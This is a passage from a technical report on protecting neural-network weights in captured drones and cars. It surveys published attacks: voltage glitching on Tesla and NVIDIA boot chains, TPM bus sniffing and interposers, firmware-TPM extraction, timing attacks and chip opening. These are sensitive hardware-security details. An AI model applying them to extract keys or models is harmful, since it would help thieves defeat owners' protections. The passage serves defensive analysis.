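The researchers attacked the start of the chain with voltage glitching, a form of fault injection that briefly drops the supply voltage. Tesla's boot ROM holds the fingerprint of a root certificate, the file the chip uses to check every later signature. The researchers put their own certificate on the flash chip and glitched the security processor while it compared that certificate's fingerprint with the stored one. Usually the start-up failed, but occasionally the processor accepted the false certificate. The later checks then worked correctly but used the researchers' keys, so the processor accepted any program the researchers had signed.

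On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. Their equipment made 33 attempts a second, so a success came about every six seconds and the whole test took half an hour. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 206 chance of success, half a minute of attempts has about a 99% chance. The low success rate per attempt offers almost no protection because the captor can keep trying.

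These figures don't include the preparation. The researchers had to open the computer, remove components from the board and work out the structure of Tesla's start-up software. They controlled the attack with a Raspberry Pi Pico, a hobbyist circuit board that costs a few dollars. Most of the expense is skilled labour, and another team can skip much of that labour by reading the results. The measurement also comes from a single chip, and others may be easier or harder to disturb.

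Kühnapfel and colleagues list the weight encryption key and the board key, which the car uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers, among the things an attacker can extract. They also list the key that encrypts the storage, but with a question mark. The chip's root key and the keys it uses to protect the weight encryption key seemed to be safe.

An attacker who has the weight encryption key still has to copy the encrypted files, decrypt them, and work out a format that Tesla designed for its own neural processor. To run the networks elsewhere, the attacker would also need to reconstruct their architecture and the code that prepares the camera images. The researchers conclude that their attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", but they do not report having decrypted a network or run one on another computer. The remaining steps take a lot of work but require no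 further secret, and a captor who only wants to study the networks' behaviour can leave them running on the original board.

A captor with the board key might also be able to pose as the car and request newer weights from Tesla, until Tesla noticed and blocked that car. A drone maker that distributes updates this way would need to cut off each lost vehicle quickly.

### Older Autopilot computers and the Tegra X2

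In December 2023, three of the same researchers described a voltage-glitching attack on the previous Autopilot computer, Hardware 3, at the annual congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association. It let them extract any code and user data, along with the key that identifies the car to Tesla. Tesla had not publicly responded when *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display* (Halfacree, 2024) reported the result. When the team moved on to Hardware 4, they found no new defences against glitching, and the attack was mostly the same, though they had to remove more components. Tesla was already selling Hardware 4 by the time of the 2023 talk, and a company cannot fix a chip's boot ROM in cars it has already sold, so the similarity reflects slow hardware development more than indifference.

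The two generations before that, Hardware 2 and 2.5, used NVIDIA's Tegra X2 chip and kept their data on unencrypted storage. NVIDIA also sold the chip in a Jetson module for robots and drones. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, bought one of these modules and found a hidden NVIDIA test program in the chip's boot ROM. The program accepts code over a cable without checking any signature. Fuses disable this program on chips for sale, but the researchers disturbed the voltage while the chip was reading those fuses, and the chip started the test program.

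Bittner and colleagues needed about eight hours to find the right moment for the glitch. Once they knew the timing, the attack worked within ten seconds, and usually within two. Their code then ran with the highest privileges, so they could read the protected part of the boot ROM and the keys for the next stage of start-up. They concluded that an attacker could then decrypt the software that a vehicle's maker had added. An attacker could also, they noted, solder a small circuit onto the board to repeat the glitch at every start, and so run altered software in a vehicle that still appears normal.

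NVIDIA reproduced the experiment, confirmed the problem and told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. This probably includes the Orin, but the assurance is NVIDIA's own. The usual countermeasures are circuits that detect sudden voltage drops and software that checks important decisions twice. Bittner and colleagues recommend using both, since neither removes the risk completely. For chips already in use, NVIDIA suggested covering the board with tough resin or metal shielding, but a patient captor could get around this by moving the chip to a board of their own design.

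The Tegra X2 also shows how one laboratory's work can make every later attack easier. In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (December 2025), Katze described using fault injection to copy the boot ROM from a development kit. Katze then found an ordinary programming error in the ROM's USB recovery code, which an attacker can exploit without disturbing the voltage. The error affects every Tegra X2, NVIDIA cannot patch it, and Katze showed that the exploit works on Tesla's hardware.

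| Autopilot computer | Introduced | Storage | Published result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2 and 2.5 | 2016 and 2017 | Unencrypted | Full control of the start-up sequence (Katze) | USB connection |
| Hardware 3 | 2019 | Encrypted | Code, user data and the car's identification key (CCC) | Opened and modified board |
| Hardware 4 | 2023 | Encrypted | The same kind of control, and the weight encryption key (Kühnapfel and colleagues) | Opened board with more parts removed |

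Other carmakers have similar problems. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) used electromagnetic pulses to run their own code on control units from Volkswagen and BMW, without modifying the hardware. Those units connect a car's internal networks and do not run driving models, but they depend on the same kind of start-up checks.

### Reaching the Autopilot computer over the internet

An attacker does not always need physical access to the vehicle. *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs*, published in 2018 by the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes a remote takeover of a Tesla. The researchers started with a flaw in the car's web browser and used another to gain full control of the computer behind the central display. This let them send commands over the car's internal network to the Autopilot computer. Its update program still accepted a command intended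 for the factory, which let them read restricted files. One file contained a password that gave them administrator rights.

The researchers did not claim to have copied any weights, but they probably could have, because the Autopilot computers that Tesla was installing at the time had unencrypted storage. Even encrypted storage would not have helped much on a running computer. Hardware 4's secure memory protects better against this kind of intruder, who controls the main processor but has no physical access to the board.

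The flaw in the Autopilot computer existed for less than a month before Tesla fixed it in mid-2017. The Tegra X2's boot ROM, by contrast, will remain vulnerable for as long as the chips exist. Owners of connected vehicles can recover from remote attacks by sending out updates, but an update cannot retrieve a model that someone has already copied. Even a drone that flies without a radio link gets its software from a maintenance computer, which may be online.

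### Keys that stayed in the chip

The strongest evidence for the defence comes from Hardware 4, where the researchers ran their own programs on the security processor and still could not read the chip's root key. They advise designers to use keyslots wherever possible. On the Tegra X2, by contrast, Bittner and colleagues could read the fuse keys because the chip's hidden test program started before the normal software had locked them. NVIDIA states that software on the Orin cannot read keys back from their slots. Its newer Thor modules can also pass keys from one part of the chip to another without exposing them to software.

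If Tesla had kept the weight encryption key in a slot as well, the researchers could not have read it from the safety processor's memory. But a captor in control of that processor could still make the encryption hardware use the key. Kühnapfel and colleagues' results illustrate this, because the weight encryption key leaked while the chip key that protects it stayed secret. Keeping the weights secret would also require hardware that sends decrypted weights only to the neural processor's secure memory and prevents the rest of the chip from reading them, whatever software is running. The captor would then also have to defeat the memory protection or measure the chip while it computes.

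Keyslots also make decryption harder to repeat. A captor who cannot extract the chip's key has to decrypt the weights on the original chip, and a crash that destroys the chip also destroys the key. If each vehicle in a fleet has its own key, breaking into one reveals nothing about the keys in the others. But the vehicles usually run the same model, so the captor needs only one surviving chip.

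## What a trusted platform module protects and where its protection ends

Tesla and NVIDIA tie a vehicle's keys to secrets inside the main processor. A trusted platform module (TPM) can also withhold a key unless the vehicle has started exactly the software its owner expects. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, maintains the TPM standard, and laptops have included TPMs since about 2006. A TPM used this way stops a captor who removes the drive or installs different software, but it does much less against one who switches the vehicle on and lets it start normally.

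### What a TPM does

A TPM is a small security processor with its own storage and random number generator. The vehicle's main processor sends it commands from a fixed list and receives the results.

The TPM can generate a key and keep it inside. Software that needs a digital signature sends the TPM the data to sign, so the private key never enters the main processor's memory. Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLI 9670 TPM2.0 Trusted Platform Module* (2024), the data sheet for a TPM chip made for cars, lists room for only seven keys in permanent storage. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) explains that the TPM encrypts other keys with a storage key that only it can use, and the computer keeps the encrypted copies on an ordinary drive.

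Sealing also encrypts a secret so that only one particular TPM can decrypt it, but adds conditions that must hold first. The TPM can require a PIN, a particular record of which software has started, or both. The secret is usually the key to an encrypted disk, which in a drone would hold the model.

The TPM builds its record of the software during start-up. Each program measures the next one before running it and sends the result to the TPM. The measurement is a hash, a short number computed from the whole program. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash, and changing one byte of the program changes the hash completely.

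A remote computer can request this record through a process called attestation. According to *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring the software that starts a PC, the remote computer sends a random number, and the TPM signs it together with the record. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old signed record. An operator could use attestation at the base to check whether someone had altered a recovered drone's software, but a drone out of radio contact cannot send the record.

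The US National Security Agency's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes the TPM as "an observer by design". Secure boot can prevent an altered program from running, but a TPM can only record the change and withhold secrets. The agency recommends using both.

### A start-up in three measurements

The TPM keeps its record in platform configuration registers (PCRs). A draft standard for PCs, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), requires at least 24 of them. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the start-up. It can only add a measurement, and the TPM then computes

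PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two numbers end to end. These registers return to zero only when the TPM resets, which normally happens when the computer restarts.

In a toy version with two-digit numbers, H divides the joined number by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose a drone starts three programs with measurements 52, 17 and 86. The register begins at 00. Joining 00 and 52 gives 0052, which leaves a remainder of 52. Joining 52 and 17 gives 5217, which leaves 76. Joining 76 and 86 gives 7686, which leaves 23. The owner seals the disk key to the value 23.

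A captor now alters the operating system so that it copies the model as soon as the disk opens, which changes the system's measurement from 17 to 31.

| Program | Original measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement after tampering | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot program | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Operating system | 17 | 76 | 31 | 90 |
| Disk-unlocking program | 86 | 23 | 86 | 65 |

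The disk-unlocking program is unchanged, but the register ends at 65 and the TPM does not release the key. The altered operating system cannot remove its own measurement, because the boot program sent it before the operating system ran. It could still send a false measurement of the next program. In the toy version, a false measurement of 44 brings the register back to 23, so the TPM releases the key. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen register value.

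The TPM's record is only as reliable as the program that takes the first measurement, because nothing measures that program. A captor who controls it can run altered software while sending the TPM the measurements of the original software. The voltage attacks on the Tegra X2 and on Tesla's computers took control at about this point in start-up.

Exact matching also makes maintenance harder. A legitimate update changes the measurements, so the owner must reseal the key to the new values or the vehicle will be unable to unlock its own disk. When the values don't match on a Windows laptop, BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, asks the user for a recovery key, but a drone in the field would be unable to load its model. NSA recommends certain uses of TPMs but does not yet require them, citing the risk to availability on some missions.

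### A separate chip or software in the processor

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the circuit board. The one Infineon sells for cars has shielding, sensors that detect physical interference, and encrypted internal memory. The weak point of a discrete TPM is the bus, the set of wires connecting it to the main processor. A captor can reach these wires, and in many designs the disk key crosses them unencrypted when the TPM releases it. Researchers have read disk keys from these wires in laptops.

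A firmware TPM is software that runs in a protected part of the main processor, so it has no exposed wires. It is only as secure as that part of the processor. Jacob and colleagues extracted the complete contents of firmware TPMs on AMD chips.

NVIDIA added a firmware TPM to its Jetson software with version 6.1, so a drone built around a recent Jetson does not need a separate TPM chip. According to NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM*, the drone's maker still has to set it up during manufacturing, with secure boot, a secret number fused into each module, and a certificate for each TPM. A newer edition of that document covers the Thor modules as well as the Orin. Infineon's TPM chip comes with its key and certificate already installed.

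On a Jetson, the processor's start-up programs load the firmware TPM, which derives its secrets partly from the processor's fuses. A captor who breaks that start-up chain may get the TPM's secrets too. A discrete TPM keeps its secrets on a different chip, which the captor would have to attack separately.

Whether a discrete or firmware TPM is better depends on the key. NSA does not favor either type overall, noting that discrete chips often have stronger tamper protection but are more exposed to eavesdropping. A key that signs messages can stay inside a discrete TPM permanently, so eavesdropping on the bus does not reveal it. A disk key has to leave the TPM, so a firmware TPM has an advantage there because it has no exposed wires.

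### The disk key has to leave the TPM

Like the Jetson's disk encryption, a TPM does not protect weights in use. Jacob and colleagues point out that once the TPM has released the disk key to the main processor, the operating system has to protect both the data and the key. Naskar's program for copying models from a Jetson's memory would work equally well on a module with a TPM.

Running the network inside the TPM would avoid this, but TPMs are much too small and slow. Infineon's car chip has 6,962 bytes of free permanent storage. The gate detector in *On Your Own* has 3.2 million weights, which need about 460 times as much space even at one byte each. The main processor would have to send the encrypted weights to the TPM again for every camera image. The bus carries one bit per clock cycle, and Infineon's chip accepts at most 43 million cycles a second, so sending the weights once takes at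 least

(3,200,000 × 8) ÷ 43,000,000 ≈ 0.6 seconds

The Delft racing drone takes a new image every 11 milliseconds, so it would take more than 50 images in the time needed to send the trusted platform module (TPM) the weights for processing one. At 24 million cycles a second, the fastest speed that the Trusted Computing Group requires a PC's TPM to support, the transfer takes about 1.1 seconds. Both figures leave out the time the TPM would need for the arithmetic and the four bytes of instructions and addressing sent with each block of up to 64 bytes of data.

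A very small network could fit in a TPM's storage. The Delft drone's control policy has 10,180 weights, and the draft PC standard requires 11,026 bytes of general storage, enough for the policy at one byte per weight. But a TPM has commands for tasks such as managing keys, hashing and signing, and none for running a neural network. To use the weights, the main processor would have to read them out into its own memory again.

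In principle, the TPM could also decrypt the weights itself at start-up and keep the key inside. Moving the gate detector's weights in and out of the TPM would take a few seconds, which might be acceptable before take-off. The decrypted weights would still end up in working memory.

### An unaltered vehicle passes the check

The registers show which software started, but not whether an attacker has taken it over since. Tencent's researchers broke into a Tesla through a flaw in its web browser, and such an attack can succeed without changing any program the vehicle measured at start-up. The registers would keep their expected values, and the TPM would already have released the disk key. Checking software continuously while it runs could help an operator notice the attack, but the NSA reported in 2024 that no finished product combined the parts needed to do this.

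A captor with a working vehicle can satisfy the sealing condition without breaking in, simply by connecting a charged battery. The vehicle starts its original software, the measurements match, and the TPM releases the key as it would for the owner. The registers describe the software and contain no information about who has the vehicle or where it is.

The same is true of a stolen laptop, but the thief then faces a login screen. Jacob and colleagues describe this as the intended design, in which the TPM ensures that genuine software is running and that software decides who may see the data. A drone has to load and run its model without a login, so its captor has black-box access at once. Getting the weights takes more work, because starting the drone does not give the captor administrator rights. The captor also needs a software flaw, a debugging connection that the maker left open, or a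 way to read the hardware directly.

Sealing conditions can include counters and time limits, so an owner could have the TPM stop releasing the key after a set number of starts. This would hinder a captor's laboratory work if it needs thousands of restarts. But a captor needs only one start to load the model into memory, and a limit low enough to prevent that could also disable a drone that restarts in flight after a brief power failure.

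### A PIN needs someone to type it

On laptops, the usual remedy is to require a PIN as well. The TPM then checks both the registers and the PIN before releasing the disk key, so switching the machine on is no longer enough. Short PINs work because the TPM limits guessing. Jacob and colleagues report that Windows allows one attempt every ten minutes after 32 failures. At that rate, trying every four-digit PIN takes about 69 days, which a patient captor could wait. Trying every six-digit PIN takes about 19 years, and by then the model would probably no longer be useful.

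A vehicle that restarts by itself has nobody to type the PIN. Storing the PIN on board defeats its purpose, because the captor then has it too. An operator could enter it before launch, but as with loading the key before launch, the vehicle then cannot restart by itself after a power failure.

The third premise of the argument, that the vehicle must be able to reach its key unaided, therefore still holds with a TPM. The TPM makes the key available only to certain software, but if that software can start by itself, it can also do so after the vehicle is captured.

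### What a captor still cannot do

A TPM that has not been compromised stops several simpler attacks. A captor who removes the drive, or finds it intact beside a destroyed TPM, cannot read the drive unless the owner kept another copy of the key on board. A key locked inside the processor gives the same protection.

A captor who installs a modified operating system doesn't get the key either. Secure boot already blocks unsigned software, but it may accept an old version that the maker signed before discovering a flaw. If the owner has sealed the key to measurements of the current version, the old version starts but cannot unlock the disk. Sealing the key this way helps only if the vehicle was up to date when it was lost. It doesn't protect against flaws published later, which a captor can exploit without changing any measurement.

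The TPM protects identity keys better than it protects models. An article in Military Embedded Systems recommends a TPM for drones because a captor might otherwise copy the keys that prove a drone's identity to its base station and use them in another system. This cryptography is small enough for the TPM to do internally, so the keys never need to leave it. A captor with the working drone may still be able to make its TPM sign messages, but cannot copy the key, and the owner can stop trusting that one drone.

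### TPMs in drones

Most public plans for TPMs in drones concern identity and communications. In the design document *Aircraft Hardware Identity*, the American drone company DroneUp makes a TPM its first choice for proving an aircraft's identity. At the factory, the drone's maker would sign a certificate linking the drone's serial number to its TPM's key, so that nobody could swap the chip unnoticed. DroneUp prefers discrete TPMs because firmware TPMs share the main processor's weaknesses.

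A TPM is small enough for a drone and needs little power. DroneUp estimates that a discrete TPM weighs 0.3 to 1 gram and draws 10 to 20 milliamps while signing. But the chip must withstand vibration and temperatures from −40 to 85 degrees Celsius, which ordinary laptop parts may not. The design is unfinished, and the company has not decided which TPM chips to approve. Drones without suitable hardware would keep their keys in an encrypted software store and receive a lower trust rating.

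COMP4DRONES's *Generic API and component for trusted communication* describes work on a standard way to equip drones with a security chip that can store secret keys and handle the sensitive steps of setting up an encrypted connection. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) mentions a small experimental drone, built under the HACMS research programme, that used attestation. The survey warns that managing the necessary keys could be difficult across large fleets.

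Since 2014, the US Department of Defense has told its branches to buy computers with TPMs, and NSA says its security rules require them on many devices. Its examples are laptops, tablets, servers and similar equipment, so the rule is poor evidence of what American drones carry. None of the drone projects described here uses a TPM to seal the key to a neural network. The Jetson Orin modules recovered in Ukraine belong to a family that can run NVIDIA's firmware TPM, but the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone had not encrypted the data that a TPM would have helped protect.

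## Known attacks on trusted platform modules

Since 2010, researchers have extracted secrets from TPMs by tapping the wires that lead to them, taking over the processors that run them, timing their calculations and opening the chips. Some of these attacks would give a captor the key to a drone's encrypted disk, and with it the model. Others expose only keys for signing messages, or let an attacker pass off a fake key as genuine.

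### Listening to the wires

Moxa sells small Linux computers for industrial sites, and some of them use a discrete TPM to hold the key to an encrypted disk. Like drones, industrial computers usually have to restart without anyone at a keyboard. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0714* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database of security flaws, describes how an attacker can open one of these Moxa computers, record the traffic between the TPM and the main processor, and use the recording to decrypt the storage. The disk key crosses the bus in readable form, so the attacker doesn't have to break the encryption or damage the TPM.

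INCIBE rates the flaw as serious but stresses that the attacker needs possession of the device, suitable equipment and time to analyse the signals. HP (2026) describes a similar attack on laptops as much less demanding, requiring under a minute, $20 of hardware and a couple of hours of training. HP was launching a product that prevents such attacks, and its one-minute figure presumably leaves out the time needed to study a particular laptop beforehand. A captor with a drone in a laboratory can meet either set of requirements.

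Reading secrets from the bus that connects a TPM to the processor is a well-known attack on laptops. *faulTPM* credits Winter and Dietrich with an early demonstration that used fairly cheap equipment. *tpm sniffing* describes a later test by the Dolos Group, a security company, on a laptop protected by BitLocker. The laptop started Windows without asking for a PIN, so the testers could read the disk key from the bus and decrypt a copy of the drive. They then used secrets on the drive to get into the customer's network. Secura's *TPM sniffing attacks against non-BitLocker targets* extends the method to other disk encryption software. Microsoft advises adding a PIN, but a drone that restarts by itself cannot use one.

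### Moxa's failed fix

The usual remedy for eavesdropping is an encrypted session between the processor and the TPM. In its common form, it works like this:

1. The processor picks a random number, called a salt, and encrypts it with a public key. Only the TPM has the matching private key.
2. The TPM decrypts the salt, and both sides use it to compute the same temporary key.
3. The TPM encrypts the disk key with the temporary key before sending it over the bus.

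An eavesdropper then records only an encrypted salt and an encrypted disk key. *TPM Security*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes this kind of protection for the kernel's own communication with the TPM, including when the TPM releases a sealed key.

Moxa added session encryption to its software but set up the session incorrectly. The company acknowledged in *CVE-2026-9266*, an advisory of 12 June 2026, that the encryption provided "no effective protection" and that an attacker could still obtain the disk key from the bus. An owner would have had trouble noticing, because a computer starts and runs the same way whether or not the session is configured correctly.

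The flaw affected nine product series. Moxa issued new software for eight of them, but for the ninth it could only advise owners to keep the computer where strangers cannot reach it. The owner of a drone over enemy territory cannot follow that advice. Owners of the other eight have to install the second fix before they lose a machine.

### Impersonating the processor

A correctly configured session stops a captor who only listens to the traffic between the two chips, but not one who puts a device between them and changes that traffic. *TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) showed that such a device, called an interposer, can undermine measured start-up, attestation and sealed storage. *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, a 2022 OSFC conference talk, put the cost of the equipment at less than $30.

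In the toy example of a drone's start-up, the TPM withheld the disk key because the altered operating system's measurement was 31 instead of 17. An interposer can change the 31 back to 17 before it reaches the TPM, which then releases the key to the altered system. The captor does not need to break the hash function, because the TPM correctly processes a false measurement.

The captor may not need the drone's processor to get the disk key. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public comment, lists stealing the TPM and sending it commands directly among the possible attacks. A crash might destroy a drone's processor but leave the TPM chip and the drive intact. If the owner sealed the disk key only to measurements, a captor who knows the expected values could then send them to the TPM from another computer and ask for the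 key. A firmware TPM avoids this problem because a crash that destroys the processor also destroys the TPM's secrets.

The underlying weakness is that an ordinary TPM cannot reliably recognise its own processor. In *DOSing the TPM to leak the rootfs encryption key*, a March 2025 discussion among Linux developers on systemd-devel, a contributor pointed out that phone makers solve this by permanently pairing the security chip with the processor, but knew of no way to do the same with a TPM. A year later, HP announced a way to do so for its business laptops, using an encrypted link and a TPM that stops working if removed. HP has offered the design to the Trusted Computing Group as a standard, but has announced it only for laptops.

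The Trusted Computing Group's draft has the processor compute an identity key from a secret inside the chip and measurements of its early start-up software. If the captor changes that software, the processor gets a different identity key and cannot use secrets that the owner tied to the original one. Giving the processor a permanent password for the TPM would be simpler, but the group considers this insufficient because an attacker who can tamper with the bus may also be able to replace the start-up software with software that misuses the password.

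This would block the substitution in the toy example, because the processor keeps its own record of what it started. But the draft is meant for data centres, and it relies on a trustworthy remote computer to check that the right processor and TPM are working together. A drone without a link cannot reach such a computer, although tying the disk key to the processor's identity would still work on board. The draft also does not cover attacks in which someone opens either chip or reads the key from the processor's memory.

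### Taking over the processor that runs the TPM

A firmware TPM has no exposed bus, so a captor has to attack the processor that runs it. In AMD processors, the TPM runs on a small built-in security processor. This processor stores the TPM's data on an ordinary flash chip on the circuit board, encrypted with keys that it computes from a 128-bit secret unique to each AMD processor. Anyone who learns the secret can copy the flash chip's data and decrypt the TPM's entire contents.

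Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, compromised this security processor while studying AMD's protection for rented cloud servers. They used voltage glitching to make the processor accept their public key instead of AMD's, much like the later attack on Tesla's Hardware 4. Their main equipment was a $30 microcontroller and a $12 flash chip programmer.

In *faulTPM*, Jacob and colleagues adapted the method to desktop and laptop processors and used it to break the firmware TPM. They ran their own program on the security processor to obtain a value from which they could compute the TPM's storage keys. They tested the attack on one laptop and two desktop processors, using less than $200 of equipment. With practice, they needed two to three hours for a new machine. They could then open the same TPM again in about 15 minutes, using only a fresh copy of the flash chip's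 contents.

Sealing conditions do not help against this attack. The TPM's software checks the registers and the PIN before it releases a secret, but the secret's encryption depends on neither. Jacob and colleagues could therefore decrypt the secret without satisfying the conditions. On a laptop whose disk was protected only by the TPM, they recovered the BitLocker key and read the disk.

A PIN helps only if the disk encryption software also uses it to encrypt the key. BitLocker does, and it slows each guess by repeating a hash calculation about a million times. But once the attacker has broken the TPM, its limit on guessing no longer applies, and a graphics processor can try about 1,000 PINs a second. At that rate, trying every four-digit PIN takes ten seconds, and every six-digit PIN about 17 minutes.

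The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll gave weaker protection than BitLocker, because the version that Jacob and colleagues examined relied entirely on the TPM to check the PIN. An attacker who had broken the TPM could therefore read the disk key without guessing the PIN. The researchers advised the tool's developers to make the disk encryption depend on the PIN as well. Robots and drones commonly run Linux, so this flaw matters more to their makers than BitLocker's design does.

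An operator who loads a secret before launch could use a long random key instead of a PIN. An attacker could not feasibly guess the key, even after breaking the TPM. Jacob and colleagues likewise conclude that a good passphrase without a TPM protects a disk better than a vulnerable firmware TPM with a short numeric PIN. As with a PIN, though, the vehicle could not restart by itself.

AMD cannot fix the affected processors with an update, because the weakness is in the hardware and the permanent start-up code. AMD's older Zen 1 and Zen+ processors use a different storage format, but a flaw in their permanent start-up code makes voltage glitching unnecessary. Jacob and colleagues note that Intel has added circuits to its equivalent security processor to detect voltage glitching. They did not test NVIDIA's firmware TPM, so their success rate is weak evidence of how vulnerable a Jetson is. But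 an attack that broke a Jetson's start-up chain could have the same result.

Jacob and colleagues still consider a firmware TPM somewhat safer than a discrete one for a disk that unlocks without a PIN, because their attack on firmware TPMs is harder than intercepting data on a discrete TPM's bus.

### Timing and physical leaks

An attacker can sometimes work out a key from how long the TPM takes to use it. In 2019, Daniel Moghimi, Berk Sunar, Thomas Eisenbarth and Nadia Heninger published TPM-FAIL, a timing attack on keys that TPMs use for digital signatures. For a common type of signature, the TPM's calculation satisfies

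s·k = h + r·d

where the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed public number. The values s and r make up the signature, and h comes from the message, so an observer can know all three. The private key d is always the same, but the TPM picks a new secret number k for every signature. One equation with two unknowns does not reveal d, and each further signature adds another unknown k.

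The vulnerable TPMs took slightly less time to sign when k was small. By timing many signatures, the researchers could pick out those with a small k. Each of these narrows the possible values of d a little, and after enough of them only one value fits.

The Register's *Don't trust the Trusted Platform Module* reports that researchers recovered a key from Intel's firmware TPM in 4 to 20 minutes with access to the computer. They could also steal a network server's key from another computer in about five hours. A discrete TPM from STMicroelectronics had a similar flaw. An Infineon chip showed timing variations that the researchers could not exploit, and a Nuvoton chip showed none in the calculation tested. Intel issued a patch, and STMicroelectronics released a new version of its chip.

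A captor could have used TPM-FAIL to copy a drone's identity key and impersonate the drone from any computer. The attack would not have unlocked the drone's encrypted disk, because the keys it recovers are for signing.

Nuvoton's chips did well in the 2019 test of signature timing, but a flaw in its NPCT7xx series was published in May 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) reports that an attacker physically near the TPM can use a side channel to extract a key for elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, the method of agreeing on a shared secret that Tesla uses to deliver its weight encryption key. The flaw's assigned category covers physical leaks such as power use and electromagnetic emissions, and the 2019 test would not have revealed it.

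Robin Muller and Roman Korkikian found the Nuvoton flaw. The attack is complex and requires high privileges and physical access, and its severity score is 3.8 out of 10. Nuvoton fixed the flaw in firmware version 7.2.4.0. Vulners' *Nuvoton ECHD Key Security Update* (2026) records that HP released firmware for its affected computers a day after the flaw became public.

The extracted key could help a captor obtain the disk key. A TPM can use the same key-agreement method to protect the salt of an encrypted session. A captor who has recorded such a session and extracts the private key that protects its salt may be able to recover the disk key from the recording. No one has published a demonstration of this attack on a Nuvoton chip, and a captor who can already impersonate the processor on the bus would have an easier way to get the disk key.

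### Opening the chip

In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army security specialist, told the Black Hat security conference how he had broken into an Infineon TPM. He opened the chip, got past a protective wire mesh, and tapped the connections inside with a tiny needle. The chip also had traps that could disable it if he made a mistake. The attack let him read data that never crosses the external bus. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) reports that this included all of the chip's stored data and encryption keys.

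CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* reports that the work took six months, while Wilson says about nine. Tarnovsky used up many chips and needles, and time on an electron microscope cost $350 an hour. He said he spent most of the time learning how to do it, and that "once you know what to do, it's not incredibly hard."

A captor may have only one TPM that holds the key to a particular drone, and destroying the chip would destroy the key. But TPMs are sold commercially, so the captor can practise on other chips of the same type first. An army that recovers many drones carrying the same AI model also gets more than one attempt.

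Infineon told CBS News that it had known such an attack was possible, but that the skill required made the risk manageable and that an attacker would break only "one computer" at a time. This answer is reassuring for a company with thousands of laptops holding different data, but less so for a drone maker that puts the same weights on every aircraft. The Trusted Computing Group replied that it had never claimed a TPM could withstand a physical attack by someone with unlimited time, equipment, skill and money.

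Tarnovsky's result applies to an old chip, whose instructions he could read unencrypted. Infineon's current TPM for cars encrypts its internal memory. In 2023, Jacob and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attack that had exposed the complete contents of a discrete TPM, which seems to conflict with press accounts of Tarnovsky's work. His attack is good evidence that a skilled person could open a leading chip in 2010, but we can infer little from it about the cost of opening one today.

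### Mistakes in shared code

The Trusted Computing Group publishes sample code that manufacturers can use in their TPMs, so one mistake can appear in products from several companies. *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (CERT Coordination Center, 11 August 2026) describes two such mistakes, which researchers at Intel found. Exploiting either one requires privileged access to the interface through which software sends commands to the TPM.

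CVE-2026-6726 lets an attacker make a TPM certify a key that it does not hold. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026), the code reused memory without clearing the name of the key previously stored there. An attacker could use the leftover name to obtain a certificate for a key stored outside the TPM, then use that key to sign false reports about what software a computer had started. If an enemy altered a drone and the owner later recovered it, false reports might lead the owner's base to accept it as unaltered, but they would not unlock the drone's disk.

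CVE-2026-6727 is a timing flaw in the way the code decrypts messages with RSA, a widely used type of public-key encryption. The attacker sends the TPM a series of altered messages and times its responses, each of which reveals roughly one bit of the original message. STMicroelectronics' *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) estimates that the attack takes about two hours on the company's chips with a 2,048-bit key. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a faster TPM that takes a tenth of a second per response. At that rate, 2,048 responses would take less than four minutes.

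The attack can decrypt messages encrypted for the TPM, though it does not reveal the RSA key itself. According to STMicroelectronics, these messages include session salts and packages for importing keys. A captor might therefore record a drone's start-up and later use the TPM to recover the salt of its encrypted session, if the session relied on RSA. The captor could then use the salt to recover the disk key from the recording. The disk key would be at similar risk if the owner sent it to the drone in an RSA-encrypted package and the captor had a copy of the package.

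The need for privileged access is a serious obstacle for a network attacker. It is less of an obstacle for someone who has captured a drone with a discrete TPM, because they may be able to send the TPM commands over the bus without logging in to the drone. A firmware TPM has no such connection, so the captor would first have to gain control of the software on the main processor.

AMD's and Intel's firmware TPMs had both flaws. The CERT Coordination Center listed the status of NVIDIA, Infineon and Nuvoton as unknown when it last updated its notice on 12 August, so the firmware TPM on Jetson modules may or may not be affected. STMicroelectronics offered a firmware fix for two of its chips with the RSA flaw. For eight others, including the one that TPM-FAIL had broken in 2019, it recommended changes to the surrounding system, such as replacing RSA with elliptic-curve keys. Several of its newer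 chips did not have the flaw.

### What updates and certification can stop

Firmware updates can fix programming mistakes, such as the two in the shared code, and they stopped the published attacks on Intel's and Nuvoton's TPMs. They cannot repair the AMD hardware that *faulTPM* exploited or make an old chip harder to open. An update can also fail without any visible sign, as in Moxa's case, so a maker has to test that the disk key no longer crosses the bus in readable form.

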